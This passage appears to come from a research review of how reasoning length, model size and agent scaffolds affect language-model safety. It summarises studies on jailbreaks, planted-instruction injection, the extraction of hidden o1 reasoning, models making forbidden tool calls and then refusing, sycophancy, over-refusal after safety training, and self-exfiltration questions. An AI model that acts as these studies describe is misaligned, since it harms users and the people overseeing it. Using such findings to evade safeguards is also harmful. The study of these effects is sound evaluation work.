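Most measurements of refusal cover only the final answer. If users can read the reasoning, a model may reveal dangerous information there before it refuses. Tong Wu and colleagues therefore scored the reasoning separately and found it became less safe as reasoning budgets grew. For a 14-billion-parameter version of R1, the share of reasoning texts that stayed clear of planted instructions fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. On harmful requests, the corresponding score fell by 20 to 40 percentage points across models.

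The researchers argue that this happens because every token adds another chance of revealing something unsafe, just as every attempt in repeated sampling adds another chance of success. With a risk of one in 10,000 per token, the chance of at least one unsafe token is about 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000. Real risks vary from token to token, and may be close to zero once a model has started to refuse. But adding text can't reduce the number of unsafe passages already there, so a measure that counts any such passage tends to penalise length.

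How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. A secret key that appears in the reasoning has leaked, whatever the final answer contains. Dangerous instructions are also as usable in the reasoning as in the final answer. In prompt injection, however, the attacker usually wants to change the final answer, so a model that discusses a planted instruction and then rejects it has resisted the attack. Tong Wu and colleagues make this distinction, which removes much of the apparent conflict between their results and those of Zaremba and colleagues, who scored final answers.

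Some risks remain when the reasoning is hidden. In a public competition, participants extracted hidden reasoning from both o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts. A model that can call tools while it reasons may also act before it gives any answer, which is a problem of agent behaviour.

### Why the results differ

Visibility cannot explain why reasoning improved final answers in some studies and worsened them in others. Training may account for part of the difference. Zaremba and colleagues list four things that a model needs if it is to respond safely under attack:

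1. It must be able to tell instructions from other material.
2. Safety rules for the situation must exist.
3. The model must know them.
4. It must be able to apply them to unfamiliar cases.

Their experiments show that extra reasoning helps with the last of these, but do not address the other three. The prompt supplied the rule in the arithmetic task, whereas for harmful requests the model had to rely on rules it had learned in training.

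OpenAI uses a method called deliberative alignment to teach reasoning models its written safety rules and train them to apply those rules in their reasoning before they answer. In one example from Zaremba and colleagues, the model's reasoning begins by considering what OpenAI's policies require. Such training could explain why longer reasoning improved the o1 models' results on StrongREJECT and worsened those of the DeepSeek-R1 models. But the two groups of models differ in many other ways, and neither study compared the same model with and without this training.

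Smaller experiments also suggest that the content of the reasoning matters. *RAPO* (2026) counts safety-related sentences in the reasoning of Qwen3-1.7B, and finds that as jailbreaks become more complex, these sentences make up a smaller share of the reasoning and the attacks succeed more often. Yu-Hang Wu and colleagues inserted a short reminder to check for harm after Qwen3-8B had finished reasoning but before it answered. The average refusal rate under the three jailbreaks rose from 56.8% to 63.6%, still well below the model's 74.7% without reasoning.

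They favour another explanation, which they call attention dilution. A language model divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens it has read and written, so a long chain of reasoning leaves a smaller share for the original request. When they repeated the request after the reasoning, refusal rose to 61.8%, recovering about 5 of the 18 points lost, so dilution may be part of the cause.

Safety training can make a reasoning model safer but also make it refuse many more harmless prompts. Fu and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with two safety-trained versions on requests whose harm was implicit. The average safety ratio rose from 34.2% to 82.3% in one version and 55.0% in the other. The share of harmless prompts refused also rose, from 1.6% to 41.2% and 36.4%, respectively. Because training changes the weights, this comparison helps explain differences between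 models but is not evidence about reasoning length.

In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) offer a more general explanation of why some models benefit, called the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH). They propose that extra computation helps more when the components of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. A model that has already learned to cope with attacks can use the extra computation to follow its safety instructions, but a model that cannot make sense of the attacked input gains little from it.

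They started from a weakness in the OpenAI results. On deliberately altered images, a version of o1 still gave wrong answers 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning, compared with 46% initially. They therefore compared three related vision-language models with different amounts of training on altered images. They added computation by repeating a safety instruction up to five times in the prompt, and counted the rounds of optimisation an attack needed to succeed. The count rose from 6.2 to 7.4 for the model without such training, from 6.7 to 9.2 for the lightly trained one, and from 25.4 to 63.2 for the most heavily trained.

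This test lengthened the prompt, not the reasoning. The advantage of robust training was less clear in a separate test of step-by-step reasoning on 200 altered images. Reasoning raised accuracy from 38.0% to 44.5% in the model without robust training and from 56.0% to 65.5% in the model with light robust training. Only the second gain was significant by the researchers' standard, but the two gains differ by just six images. A much larger model, with 90 billion parameters and no robust training, improved by only half a percentage point on a version of the test with more possible answers.

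RICH is plausible for refusal too, but all of this evidence comes from images. RICH is also hard to apply to text because jailbreaks often consist of ordinary words. Without a separate measure of how closely a jailbreak resembles the training data, one could use RICH to explain almost any result after the fact.

The benefit of extra reasoning probably also depends on the type of mistake. It can reveal harm that a model has overlooked, as in the experiments of Fu and colleagues, but it helps less when the model already recognises the harm and fails to act on it. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes earlier work in which many poorly aligned reasoning models identified harmful prompts and remained inclined to refuse for most of their reasoning, until that inclination dropped sharply just before the answer. The paper treats it as an open question whether longer thinking helps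 a model resist manipulation or whether attacks steer the reasoning from early on.

A useful experiment would be to train two versions of the same base model, one with safety rules in its reasoning and one without, and test both at several reasoning budgets. The tests should include plain requests, jailbreaks and requests whose harm is implicit, because a model can improve on one type and get worse on another.

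### Misalignment from reasoning training

Some studies that appear to show harm from more reasoning compare models with different weights. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term "reasoning-induced misalignment" for harmful behaviour that emerges as a model's reasoning is strengthened, through reasoning patterns introduced either in training or at the time of use. Only the effects at the time of use, with the weights unchanged, bear directly on premise 2.

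In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied the form that arises from training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 examples of mathematics, code and general reasoning, none of which contained harmful material. After fine-tuning, the share of 300 harmful requests that the models fulfilled rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the 3-billion-parameter model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7-billion-parameter model. Performance on reasoning tests stayed about the same or improved.

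A simple classifier using the fine-tuned models' internal activity could distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones with about 98% accuracy. A second classifier, used to predict whether the model would refuse, did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning damaged the decision to refuse but left the recognition of harm intact. They also found that changes associated with better reasoning pointed slightly away from those associated with refusal. The resulting shift away from refusal was consistent in the larger model, but averaged close to zero across the relevant layers of the smaller one.

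The effect is far from universal. Two training runs at 14 billion parameters did not meet the researchers' criterion, which requires safety to worsen while reasoning ability holds steady or improves. Neither did models from two other families, or the 3-billion-parameter model when trained on a different dataset. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) reports that attacks succeeded less often against DeepSeek-R1 (34.9% of trials) than against its non-reasoning counterpart (39.1%), although those models may also differ in their safety training.

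A size sweep could detect this kind of misalignment if it tested models before and after reasoning training, because each version has its own weights. It would still miss the 35-point fall in Qwen3-8B's refusals, which came from switching on reasoning in a single model.

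## Varying model size and reasoning length together

Switching on reasoning cut Qwen3-8B's refusals by 35 points under one jailbreak. Neither this result from one model nor a size sweep run without reasoning can show whether a larger Qwen3 model would have lost as much. To find out, a researcher has to run several sizes at several reasoning lengths on the same test.

Suppose a small model behaves badly in 20% of cases when it answers at once and in 15% when it reasons at length, while a larger model that answers at once does so in 10%. A size sweep and a length sweep would both show improvement. If the two effects add up, the large model with long reasoning will behave badly in 5% of cases. But if the large model is better at reasoning its way around a rule, the figure could be 25%, which neither sweep would show.

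In the notation of the first section, with the scaffold held fixed, the effect of longer reasoning on a model of size N is

D(N) = R(N, t₁) − R(N, t₀).

If D is the same at every size, two separate sweeps are enough to fill in the missing combinations. Premise 3 is about how D compares with the effect of size itself, which requires measuring both effects in the same models on the same test. Gema and colleagues' work on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks could not provide that comparison, because the size trends came from an older generation of models.

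### Separating consistent from inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied both size and reasoning length. They wanted to know whether very capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically, like a "hot mess". They put each question to the same model many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

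Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. A model that picks the same wrong option every time has bias but no variance. Statisticians usually estimate both by retraining a model many times. Hägele and colleagues instead kept the weights fixed, so the scatter came from the random choice of tokens and, on exam questions, from changing the example questions in the prompt.

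Their main measure is the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over a set of questions:

error-incoherence = (sum of variance) / (sum of error).

The measure is the share of a model's errors that are inconsistent, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Because it is a share, it can rise even as both consistent and inconsistent errors fall, as in this invented example.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
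|---|---|---|
| Total error | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Bias² | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Variance | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Error-incoherence | 25% | 50% |

The larger model has a quarter of the error and half the scatter. Its error-incoherence doubles only because bias fell faster than variance.

Hägele and colleagues used several kinds of task:

- GPQA and MMLU are multiple-choice exams, the first on graduate-level science and the second on general knowledge.
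- On SWE-bench, the software benchmark, the error depends on which unit tests the agent's code fails.
- The safety questions come from the Perez collection, including the Survival Instinct set. The researchers used them both with the answer options and in an open-ended form without them.
- In a toy task, small networks learn to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function.

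The researchers collected at least 30 answers per question. For the exams, they used ten different sets of example questions and collected three answers per question with each set. The commercial models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. To study size, they used Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters with thinking switched on, and repeated the exams with Gemma 3 and Llama 3.

### Results for length and for size

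The researchers first sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average. Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length on the exams, the software tasks and the multiple-choice safety questions. On GPQA, it was at nearly the same level and rose at nearly the same rate for every size of Qwen3, even though the larger models answered more questions correctly. Open-ended safety questions have no single correct answer to measure bias against, so the researchers converted the answers into vectors representing their meaning and measured how scattered the vectors were. The scatter also generally grew with reasoning length.

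Models reason longer about harder questions, so this trend partly reflects difficulty. To control for that, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each GPQA question at the median length. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. They found a similar result on SWE-bench when they split the runs by number of actions.

The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. The researchers grouped MMLU questions by how long Qwen3-32B reasoned about them. As models grew, error-incoherence fell on the easiest group but stayed level or rose on the hardest, where the trend was noisy. Bias fell with size at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error. Error-incoherence also rose with size on the hardest MMLU questions for Gemma 3, but not for Llama 3.

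On easy questions, a larger model and a longer answer are associated with opposite changes in error-incoherence, which fits premise 3. On hard questions, both trends go in the same direction or size makes little difference. In a joint fit, length predicted error-incoherence much better than size did. The larger Qwen3 models reasoned for about as long as the small ones, so the comparison does not simply confound size with length.

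However, Hägele and colleagues set reasoning budgets only for the commercial models, whose sizes are unpublished. They did not choose how long the Qwen3 models reasoned, so the study crosses size with the length that each model happened to use. Some of the advantage of length in the fitted model is therefore probably an effect of question difficulty.

### Why larger budgets and longer answers give different results

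Setting larger reasoning budgets raised accuracy on GPQA and slightly reduced error-incoherence in o3-mini and o4-mini, but not in Sonnet 4. The reduction was much smaller than the increase in error-incoherence from naturally short to naturally long answers.

Larger reasoning budgets can make a model more consistent even if its longest attempts at a given budget are the least consistent. Suppose a model attempts one question 100 times. In 80 attempts, it reasons smoothly and reaches the same answer. In the other 20, it runs into trouble, writes more and reaches a variety of answers. Those 20 all fall in the longer half, which therefore has all the scatter. If a larger budget lets the model recover in ten of the 20, scatter falls overall, but the ten attempts that still produce stray answers remain among the longest.

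Hägele and colleagues suspect that larger budgets help by giving models more opportunity to backtrack and correct errors, though the companies do not publish how the budget settings work. On natural variation in reasoning length, *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* points out that a short chain of plausible reasoning may support only one or two of the options, while a long one could support almost any. If so, long answers would vary more because of the questions, whatever model was answering. Splitting the answers to each question at the median length does not rule this out.

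Averaging several answers has a much clearer effect. The researchers drew 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias stayed the same. In the invented example above, averaging four of the larger model's answers would cut variance from 0.05 to 0.0125 and error-incoherence from 50% to 20%. Extra test-time compute can therefore reduce error-incoherence, but an agent often cannot use this method because it cannot repeat an action in the world and average the results.

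### How accuracy affects the measure

The rise in error-incoherence with model size on hard questions may reflect accuracy more than consistency. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, entered invented sets of answers into the original study's code. A set with eight correct answers out of nine got an error-incoherence of 1.000, the maximum, while a set with the same wrong answer eight times out of nine got 0.125.

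This happens because, when each answer is a single letter, the code's average answer is almost the same as the most common one. If the most common answer is right, bias is practically zero, and the code counts even a rare mistake as variance. Hägele and colleagues also used a version based on squared differences, called the Brier score, and found similar trends. But that version is tied to accuracy too. If a model picks the correct one of two options with probability p, its error is 2(1 − p) and its variance is 2p(1 − p), so

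error-incoherence = 2p(1 − p) / 2(1 − p) = p.

On such a question, a more accurate model always has higher error-incoherence.

The same thing can happen over a whole exam. Questions that a small model always gets wrong in the same way add to total error but not to variance. Once a larger model answers them correctly, they no longer add to total error, so the share due to variance can rise even if the larger model changes its answers less often than the small one.

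Graham and colleagues therefore applied four other measures to the original data: the entropy (spread) of the answers, how often two answers to a question disagreed, how often an answer differed from the model's most common one, and how often the model missed a question it usually got right. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four fell from the smallest to the largest model in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. The same was true on GPQA. So larger models were more consistent overall, even where inconsistency made up a greater share of their errors.

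The trend with reasoning length is harder to explain this way. Accuracy was lower on questions where models reasoned longer, which would tend to lower error-incoherence, yet error-incoherence rose. Accuracy also barely differed between the shorter and longer halves of the answers to each question. Graham and colleagues' objection weakens the finding about size much more than the finding about length.

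### Will failures look like accidents?

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI systems may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They illustrate this with an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. If they are right, researchers should worry relatively more about flaws in the goals that developers train into models, and less about models that coherently pursue goals nobody trained.

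RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, is a poor measure of danger. A model with almost no bias and slightly more variance would have very high error-incoherence, but could still be capable and pursue harmful goals. RobertM also argues that error-incoherence stayed flat or fell with size in most of the experiments, and that the experiments cannot support predictions about superintelligent systems. In the toy task, for example, the smallest networks had high bias because they could not follow the path to the minimum, which is not the same as having a different goal.

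The researchers replied beneath RobertM's post. They agreed that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence. They revised the blog post, and the current paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence". But they defended the main argument. They said a model whose errors are mostly variance would be safer because any unintended goal would differ from one run to the next, whereas a deceptive model's stable goal would show up as bias. They also argued that trends measured in simple systems predict the behaviour of advanced ones better than thought experiments do.

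On size, the authors replied that two of their three settings showed a robust positive relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence. These were the toy task and a survey in which 11 people ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models for either intelligence or coherence. The third setting, which used real language models, gave mixed results. The authors rely more on reasoning length, and in their revised blog post they call it their most robust finding that variance dominates on long tasks.

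Even that finding does not establish the claim about accidents. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question every time probably lacks some knowledge, and need not have a wrong goal. Most of the tasks therefore cannot show how common wrong goals are. Variance between runs also does not show whether the model acts coherently within a run. If an agent sabotages its task in one run out of a hundred, those failures count mostly as variance, although the agent may have planned the sabotage carefully. The authors acknowledged in their reply that they had not studied whether errors within one transcript fit together.

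The safety questions come closer to measuring goals. On one question about being disconnected, which the researchers chose as one of the most variable examples, Sonnet 4's answers switched between the two options in almost every sample. This may mean that the model has no stable preference, but Graham and colleagues note that a coherent model can also vary when a question is ambiguous or when it has no preference between the options. They wrote 175 questions meant to exclude both explanations, such as what the model would do if it could copy itself out of its developers' control. They asked each question 20 times and had another model group the answers into incompatible positions. The 16 commercial models they tested averaged only about 1.06 positions per question. They turned reasoning off or set it to low where possible, so the result does not show whether long reasoning would make the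 models less consistent.

Inconsistent behaviour may also have more than one cause. *The “Hot Mess” paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026) suggests that an agent may lose track of information it read earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or understand the situation and still choose badly. It predicts that losing track of information becomes more common as reasoning gets longer. A researcher could test this by repeating the relevant information just before the model decides. The post reports no results, but Yu-Hang Wu and colleagues did something similar by repeating a harmful request after Qwen3-8B's reasoning. This recovered only some of the lost refusals, so forgetting is unlikely to be the whole explanation in that case.

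### Switching thinking on and off at several sizes

Two other studies test premise 3 more directly for safety, using Qwen3's thinking switch and counting unsafe answers instead of measuring consistency. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) tested three model sizes on about 2,000 harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a collection that includes jailbreak prompts. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested four sizes on other requests, so the two studies' rates are not directly comparable.

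| Study | Model size | Unsafe answers, thinking off | Unsafe answers, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Models Outthink Their Safety* | 8B | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| | 14B | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| | 32B | 30.9% | 41.5% |
| *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety* | 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| | 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| | 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| | 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% |

With thinking off, the largest model in each study gave fewer unsafe answers than the smallest. Thinking raised the rate of unsafe answers at every size. If reasoning had the same effect as increasing model size, it would have lowered these rates, so both studies support premise 3. The evidence is weakest for the 8B model in the second study, where the increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.0535). That study also stored the weights of its two larger models at lower precision, so its comparison between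 sizes is less controlled than its comparison between thinking on and off.

On WildJailbreak, the rate of harmful answers fell by 4.5 points between 8 and 32 billion parameters with thinking off, but was practically equal at those two sizes with thinking on. The effect of thinking was also 7.3 points greater at 32B than at 14B. If the requests are independent, that gap is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A developer who tested all three sizes without thinking and then deployed the largest with thinking on would have expected a safety gain from size that did not appear.

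*SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters on 1,128 harmful requests and found a different pattern. Thinking increased risk in the smallest Qwen3 model, reduced it in the middle sizes, and increased it again in the largest. In the middle range, size and thinking both improved safety, so a size trend would have correctly predicted the direction of thinking's effect.

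The size trend also reversed at the largest model. With thinking on, the answers' average risk score (0 to 100) fell from 65.4 at 0.6B to 4.3 at 32B, then rose to 20.7 at 235B. Gao, Yu and colleagues attribute the reversal to the largest model's tendency to help regardless of the consequences, treating harmful requests as if they had a legitimate purpose. But they tested only one model of that size, and it uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the weights process each token. That design alone probably isn't the cause, because a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with the same kind of design had the best overall safety score in the study.

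In a fourth comparison, from *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), switching on reasoning barely changed how often Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 declined to comply, with a difference of at most 1.5 percentage points. It did change how Qwen3-32B refused. Refusals without explanation fell from 18.3% to 8.9%, and those that gave an ethical reason rose from 75.4% to 82.9%.

All four studies tested Qwen3-8B, but they variously found that thinking made it clearly less safe, slightly less safe, safer, or hardly different. Model size cannot explain this disagreement. Differences in the requests probably explain much of it, since Yu-Hang Wu and colleagues found that reasoning weakened Qwen3-8B's refusals under jailbreaks but barely affected its response to plain requests. The studies also used different judges and definitions of an unsafe answer, which may have contributed. Separating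 these causes would require scoring the same answers with each study's judge.

These comparisons also have only two settings, thinking on and thinking off, so they cannot show whether the effect keeps growing as reasoning gets longer. Tong Wu and colleagues varied the reasoning budget on 12 open models, which comes closer to a full grid of model sizes and reasoning lengths. But those models came from several families with different training, so differences between them do not isolate the effect of size.

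## Safety behaviour inside agent scaffolds

Most experiments on model size and reasoning length give the model no tools and ask for a single answer. An agent scaffold changes both conditions and can make a system less safe in two ways. It can increase exposure, the number of occasions on which the model could do harm. It can also change the model's disposition, how likely it is to do harm on each occasion.

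### Exposure and disposition

Suppose that an agent has a 0.1% chance of taking a harmful action at each step, and that the steps are independent. Over n steps, the chance of at least one harmful action is

1 − 0.999^n,

which is about 18% for a task of 200 steps, although the model is no worse than before. A test with 1,000 single prompts would find one such failure on average, and more than a third of such tests would find none.

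If the scaffold also raises the chance at each step to 1%, the risk over 200 steps is about 87%. A researcher who knows the rate per step can calculate how the risk grows with the number of steps without running the long task, but must test the model inside the scaffold to find out whether the rate itself has changed.

The calculation depends heavily on steps being independent. If a model misbehaves at every step of one task in a thousand and never in the others, the average rate per step is again 0.1%, but only 0.1% of tasks go wrong, however long they are. Most experiments compare one answer or decision with and without a scaffold, so they can detect a change in disposition but provide little evidence about how errors accumulate over a long run.

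### Four benchmarks in three scaffolds

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, put the same questions to six models directly and through three simple scaffolds, which produced 60,112 scored answers. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The scaffolds worked as follows:

- In ReAct, the model alternated between reasoning and action for up to five rounds, with a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search over the prompt.
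- In the multi-agent scaffold, the same model criticised its own first answer under a different system prompt and could then revise it once.
- In map-reduce, the model split the question into sub-questions. Separate calls, known as workers, answered these without seeing the original question, and a final call, the reducer, combined their answers.

The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions. The third combines XSTest and OR-Bench to test whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones that look similar. The fourth is a set of 500 sycophancy questions from the Perez collection.

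Across all four, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% for ReAct, 75.0% for the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% for map-reduce. Gringras had decided in advance to count results as equivalent if their averages differed by less than 2 percentage points, and ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold met that standard. The 7.3-point drop for map-reduce (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1) amounts to about one extra unsafe answer in every 14 questions.

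Some of the changes behind these averages were larger. Map-reduce lowered the TruthfulQA score from 83.5% to 64.2% but raised the refusal score by 8.4 points. With the multi-agent scaffold, scores on BBQ questions rose from 96.8% to 98.6% when the passage did not contain the answer, but fell from 84.9% to 67.9% when it did. The critic's instructions mention bias, which may have made models less likely to name anyone even when the passage identified the person.

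The models differ most clearly on sycophancy. The table shows how often each model chose the answer that did not match the user's opinion. It leaves out Gemini because the provider served a different version of the model for these questions.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce | Change from direct to map-reduce (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 41.6% | 45.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
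| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 47.2% | 50.2% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 41.4% | 37.0% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 30.0% | 31.8% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 10.8% | 15.6% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| Average | 33.8% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

Opus 4.6 was the least sycophantic model when it answered directly, but under map-reduce it was more sycophantic than GPT-5.2 and Mistral, and Llama 4 almost caught up with it. The changes in Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 both exceed five standard errors if the 500 questions are independent, but Canale found many near-duplicates among sycophancy questions from the same collection. Neither change is visible in the average change of 0.4 points.

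Gringras also calculates that benchmark choice explains 15.1% of the variation in outcomes and scaffold choice only 0.5%. The scaffold can still matter when deploying a particular model, because a gain in one model can offset a loss in another.

### How much of the drop is measurement

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually drops the answer options when it splits a question. In a traced sample, 75 of the 150 prompts that entered the splitting step contained options, but at most five of the prompts sent to workers in each position did. The workers therefore answered open questions, and the reducer had to choose a letter based on their answers.

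Question format affects scores even without a scaffold. Gringras gave five models 220 questions both with and without answer options. Removing the options raised the sycophancy score from 33.7% to 53.3%, BBQ from 94.3% to 99.2% and TruthfulQA from 79.3% to 85.0%, but lowered the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, from 85.4% to 76.2%. The least sycophantic model also changed, from GPT-5.2 with options to Opus 4.6 without them. Software extracted the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open ones, so these gaps also include any difference between the two scoring methods.

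To test whether missing answer options caused the map-reduce losses, Gringras restored them to the workers' prompts for 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. This recovered 91% of the loss for Opus 4.6, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4. Much of the drop on these two benchmarks therefore probably comes from how the scaffold handles exam questions. Users of real systems rarely attach lettered options to their questions, so the 7.3-point loss is a poor guide to what map-reduce would do in ordinary use.

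The same explanation does not fit Opus 4.6's rise in sycophancy, because removing the options from direct questions made the model look 33 points less sycophantic, whereas map-reduce made it look 17 points more so. The content of the sub-questions may matter. Opus 4.6 resisted the user's view 18.7% of the time when the sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions, and 46.0% of the time, close to its direct score, when they did not. Llama 4 showed a similar gap, 12.4% against 35.8%. But these percentages come from different questions, and the models wrote the sub-questions themselves, so mentioning the user's views may not have caused the gaps.

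The wording of a scaffold's instructions can also matter more than the number of calls. In another experiment, Gringras compared chains of four calls that differed only in their instructions. With minimal instructions, BBQ accuracy changed by less than 4 points in every model. With aggressive instructions to look for bias, BBQ accuracy fell by 2.3 points in Opus 4.6 and by 22.0 in Mistral. Aggressive instructions to look for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores by up to 18.7 points.

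Gringras, the study's only author, built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Leaving Opus 4.6 out reduces the map-reduce drop to 5.6 points, still far from zero, but Gringras recommends that someone replicate the work using software built with a different model. The scaffolds were also very limited. Only about a quarter of the ReAct runs used a tool, and no tool could affect anything outside the test. Each run ended in one answer to one question, so the study does not measure risk from exposure. It compares only one model from each of six companies, so it cannot show whether scaffold effects change with model size.

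### The same requests in chat and in agent form

Exam questions about bias or opinions also don't directly test harmful action. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) used AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs harmful requests with the tools needed to carry them out. They kept each request the same and changed the surrounding instructions and tools. In the first condition, the model responded in plain chat. In the second, it had a system prompt that encouraged tool use, but no tools. In the third, it could see the relevant tools but was told to reply in text. In the fourth, it was told to use the tools to carry out the request.

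The system prompt alone barely changed how often the models refused. All eight models refused less once the tools were visible, and most refused even less when told to act. Refusal rates fell by between 15.5 and 84.4 percentage points from plain chat to tool use. The models faced a single request in both settings, so the drop reflects a change in their disposition to refuse.

Three of the model families in the study include two sizes, which allows a small size sweep in each condition.

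| Model | Chat | Tools visible, told to reply in text | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 74.4% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 79.1% | 67.3% |

In chat, the larger model's refusal rate is within 5 points of the smaller one's in every family. With tools, the larger model refuses 24 points less often in Qwen3, 51 points more often in Llama and 11 points less often in Gemma. A developer who ran the sweep only in chat would have seen almost no size trend and could not have predicted the differences with tools. This is some of the most direct evidence for premise 3 as it applies to scaffolds.

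The result still rests on two sizes per family, which the companies may have trained differently. Chat refusal was so close to 100% that it had little room to rise, so a harder test might have shown a trend in chat as well. A language model judged the chat replies while software checked for tool calls, which adds some uncertainty to the gap between chat and tool use but does not affect comparisons between sizes in the same column. Rodríguez and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning where they could, so the figures do not show what happens when an agent reasons before it acts.

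Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, made a similar comparison with requests from finance, healthcare, education and law. They took the requests that a model refused in chat and calculated

divergence = (refused requests whose tool version led to an unsafe call) / (all refused requests).

Divergence ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B and did not follow model size. Llama-3.1-70B was at 23%, between Gemma 3 27B at 13% and Mistral-7B at 29%, though these models come from different families. Command R's figure is low partly because it called tools on only 11% of harmful requests. All of those calls were unsafe.

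A high divergence does not by itself show that tools made a model less safe. A model that refused a random three quarters of requests each time would comply with a quarter of the requests it had first refused on a second attempt, even if both attempts were in chat. The overall rates suggest that this random variation matters. Qwen3-14B failed to refuse about 25% of requests in chat and made unsafe calls on 54% with tools, a clear deterioration, but Gemma failed to refuse 37% in chat and made unsafe calls on only 17% with tools. Failing to refuse and making an unsafe call are different outcomes, so the two rates are not directly comparable. The tool versions also named particular tools, so their wording differed from that of the chat versions. The study supports only the narrower claim that refusing a request in chat does not guarantee safe conduct with tools.

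Sometimes a model takes a harmful action and refuses the request in the same run. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, looked for runs in which a model called a forbidden tool and then refused in its final message. They tested six frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on simulated tools in six professional fields. All six models produced such runs, 219 in total, even when the system prompt told them to check whether each action was authorised. A grader who read only the final message would have counted those runs as safe.

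The size of the drop varies greatly between tests. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) reports that the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 58% in chat form to 3% in agent form with the model unchanged, a much larger drop than Rodríguez and colleagues found for Gemma.

### Model and scaffold in combination

A product's scaffold also contains its own instructions, background material and sequence of model calls. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) compared four OpenAI models with and without five published scaffolds for scientific work. They sent each of 50 harmful chemistry requests three times, without any jailbreak, and counted a request as a failure if any reply gave harmful help. The table shows the change in failure rate, in percentage points, when they added a scaffold.

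| Scaffold | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 |
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 |

Each request is worth 2 percentage points, so the smallest changes mean little. DrugAgent raised GPT-5.2's failure rate from 2% to 72%, which is far too large an increase to be chance, but it made no difference to GPT-6-Luna. Newer safety training may explain that, but the models differ in too many ways to be sure. Part of GPT-5.2's increase may have come from the model becoming more capable rather than more willing to help, because a reply that tries to help but gets the chemistry wrong may not count as a failure. Lee and colleagues did not test which parts of a scaffold cause the changes.

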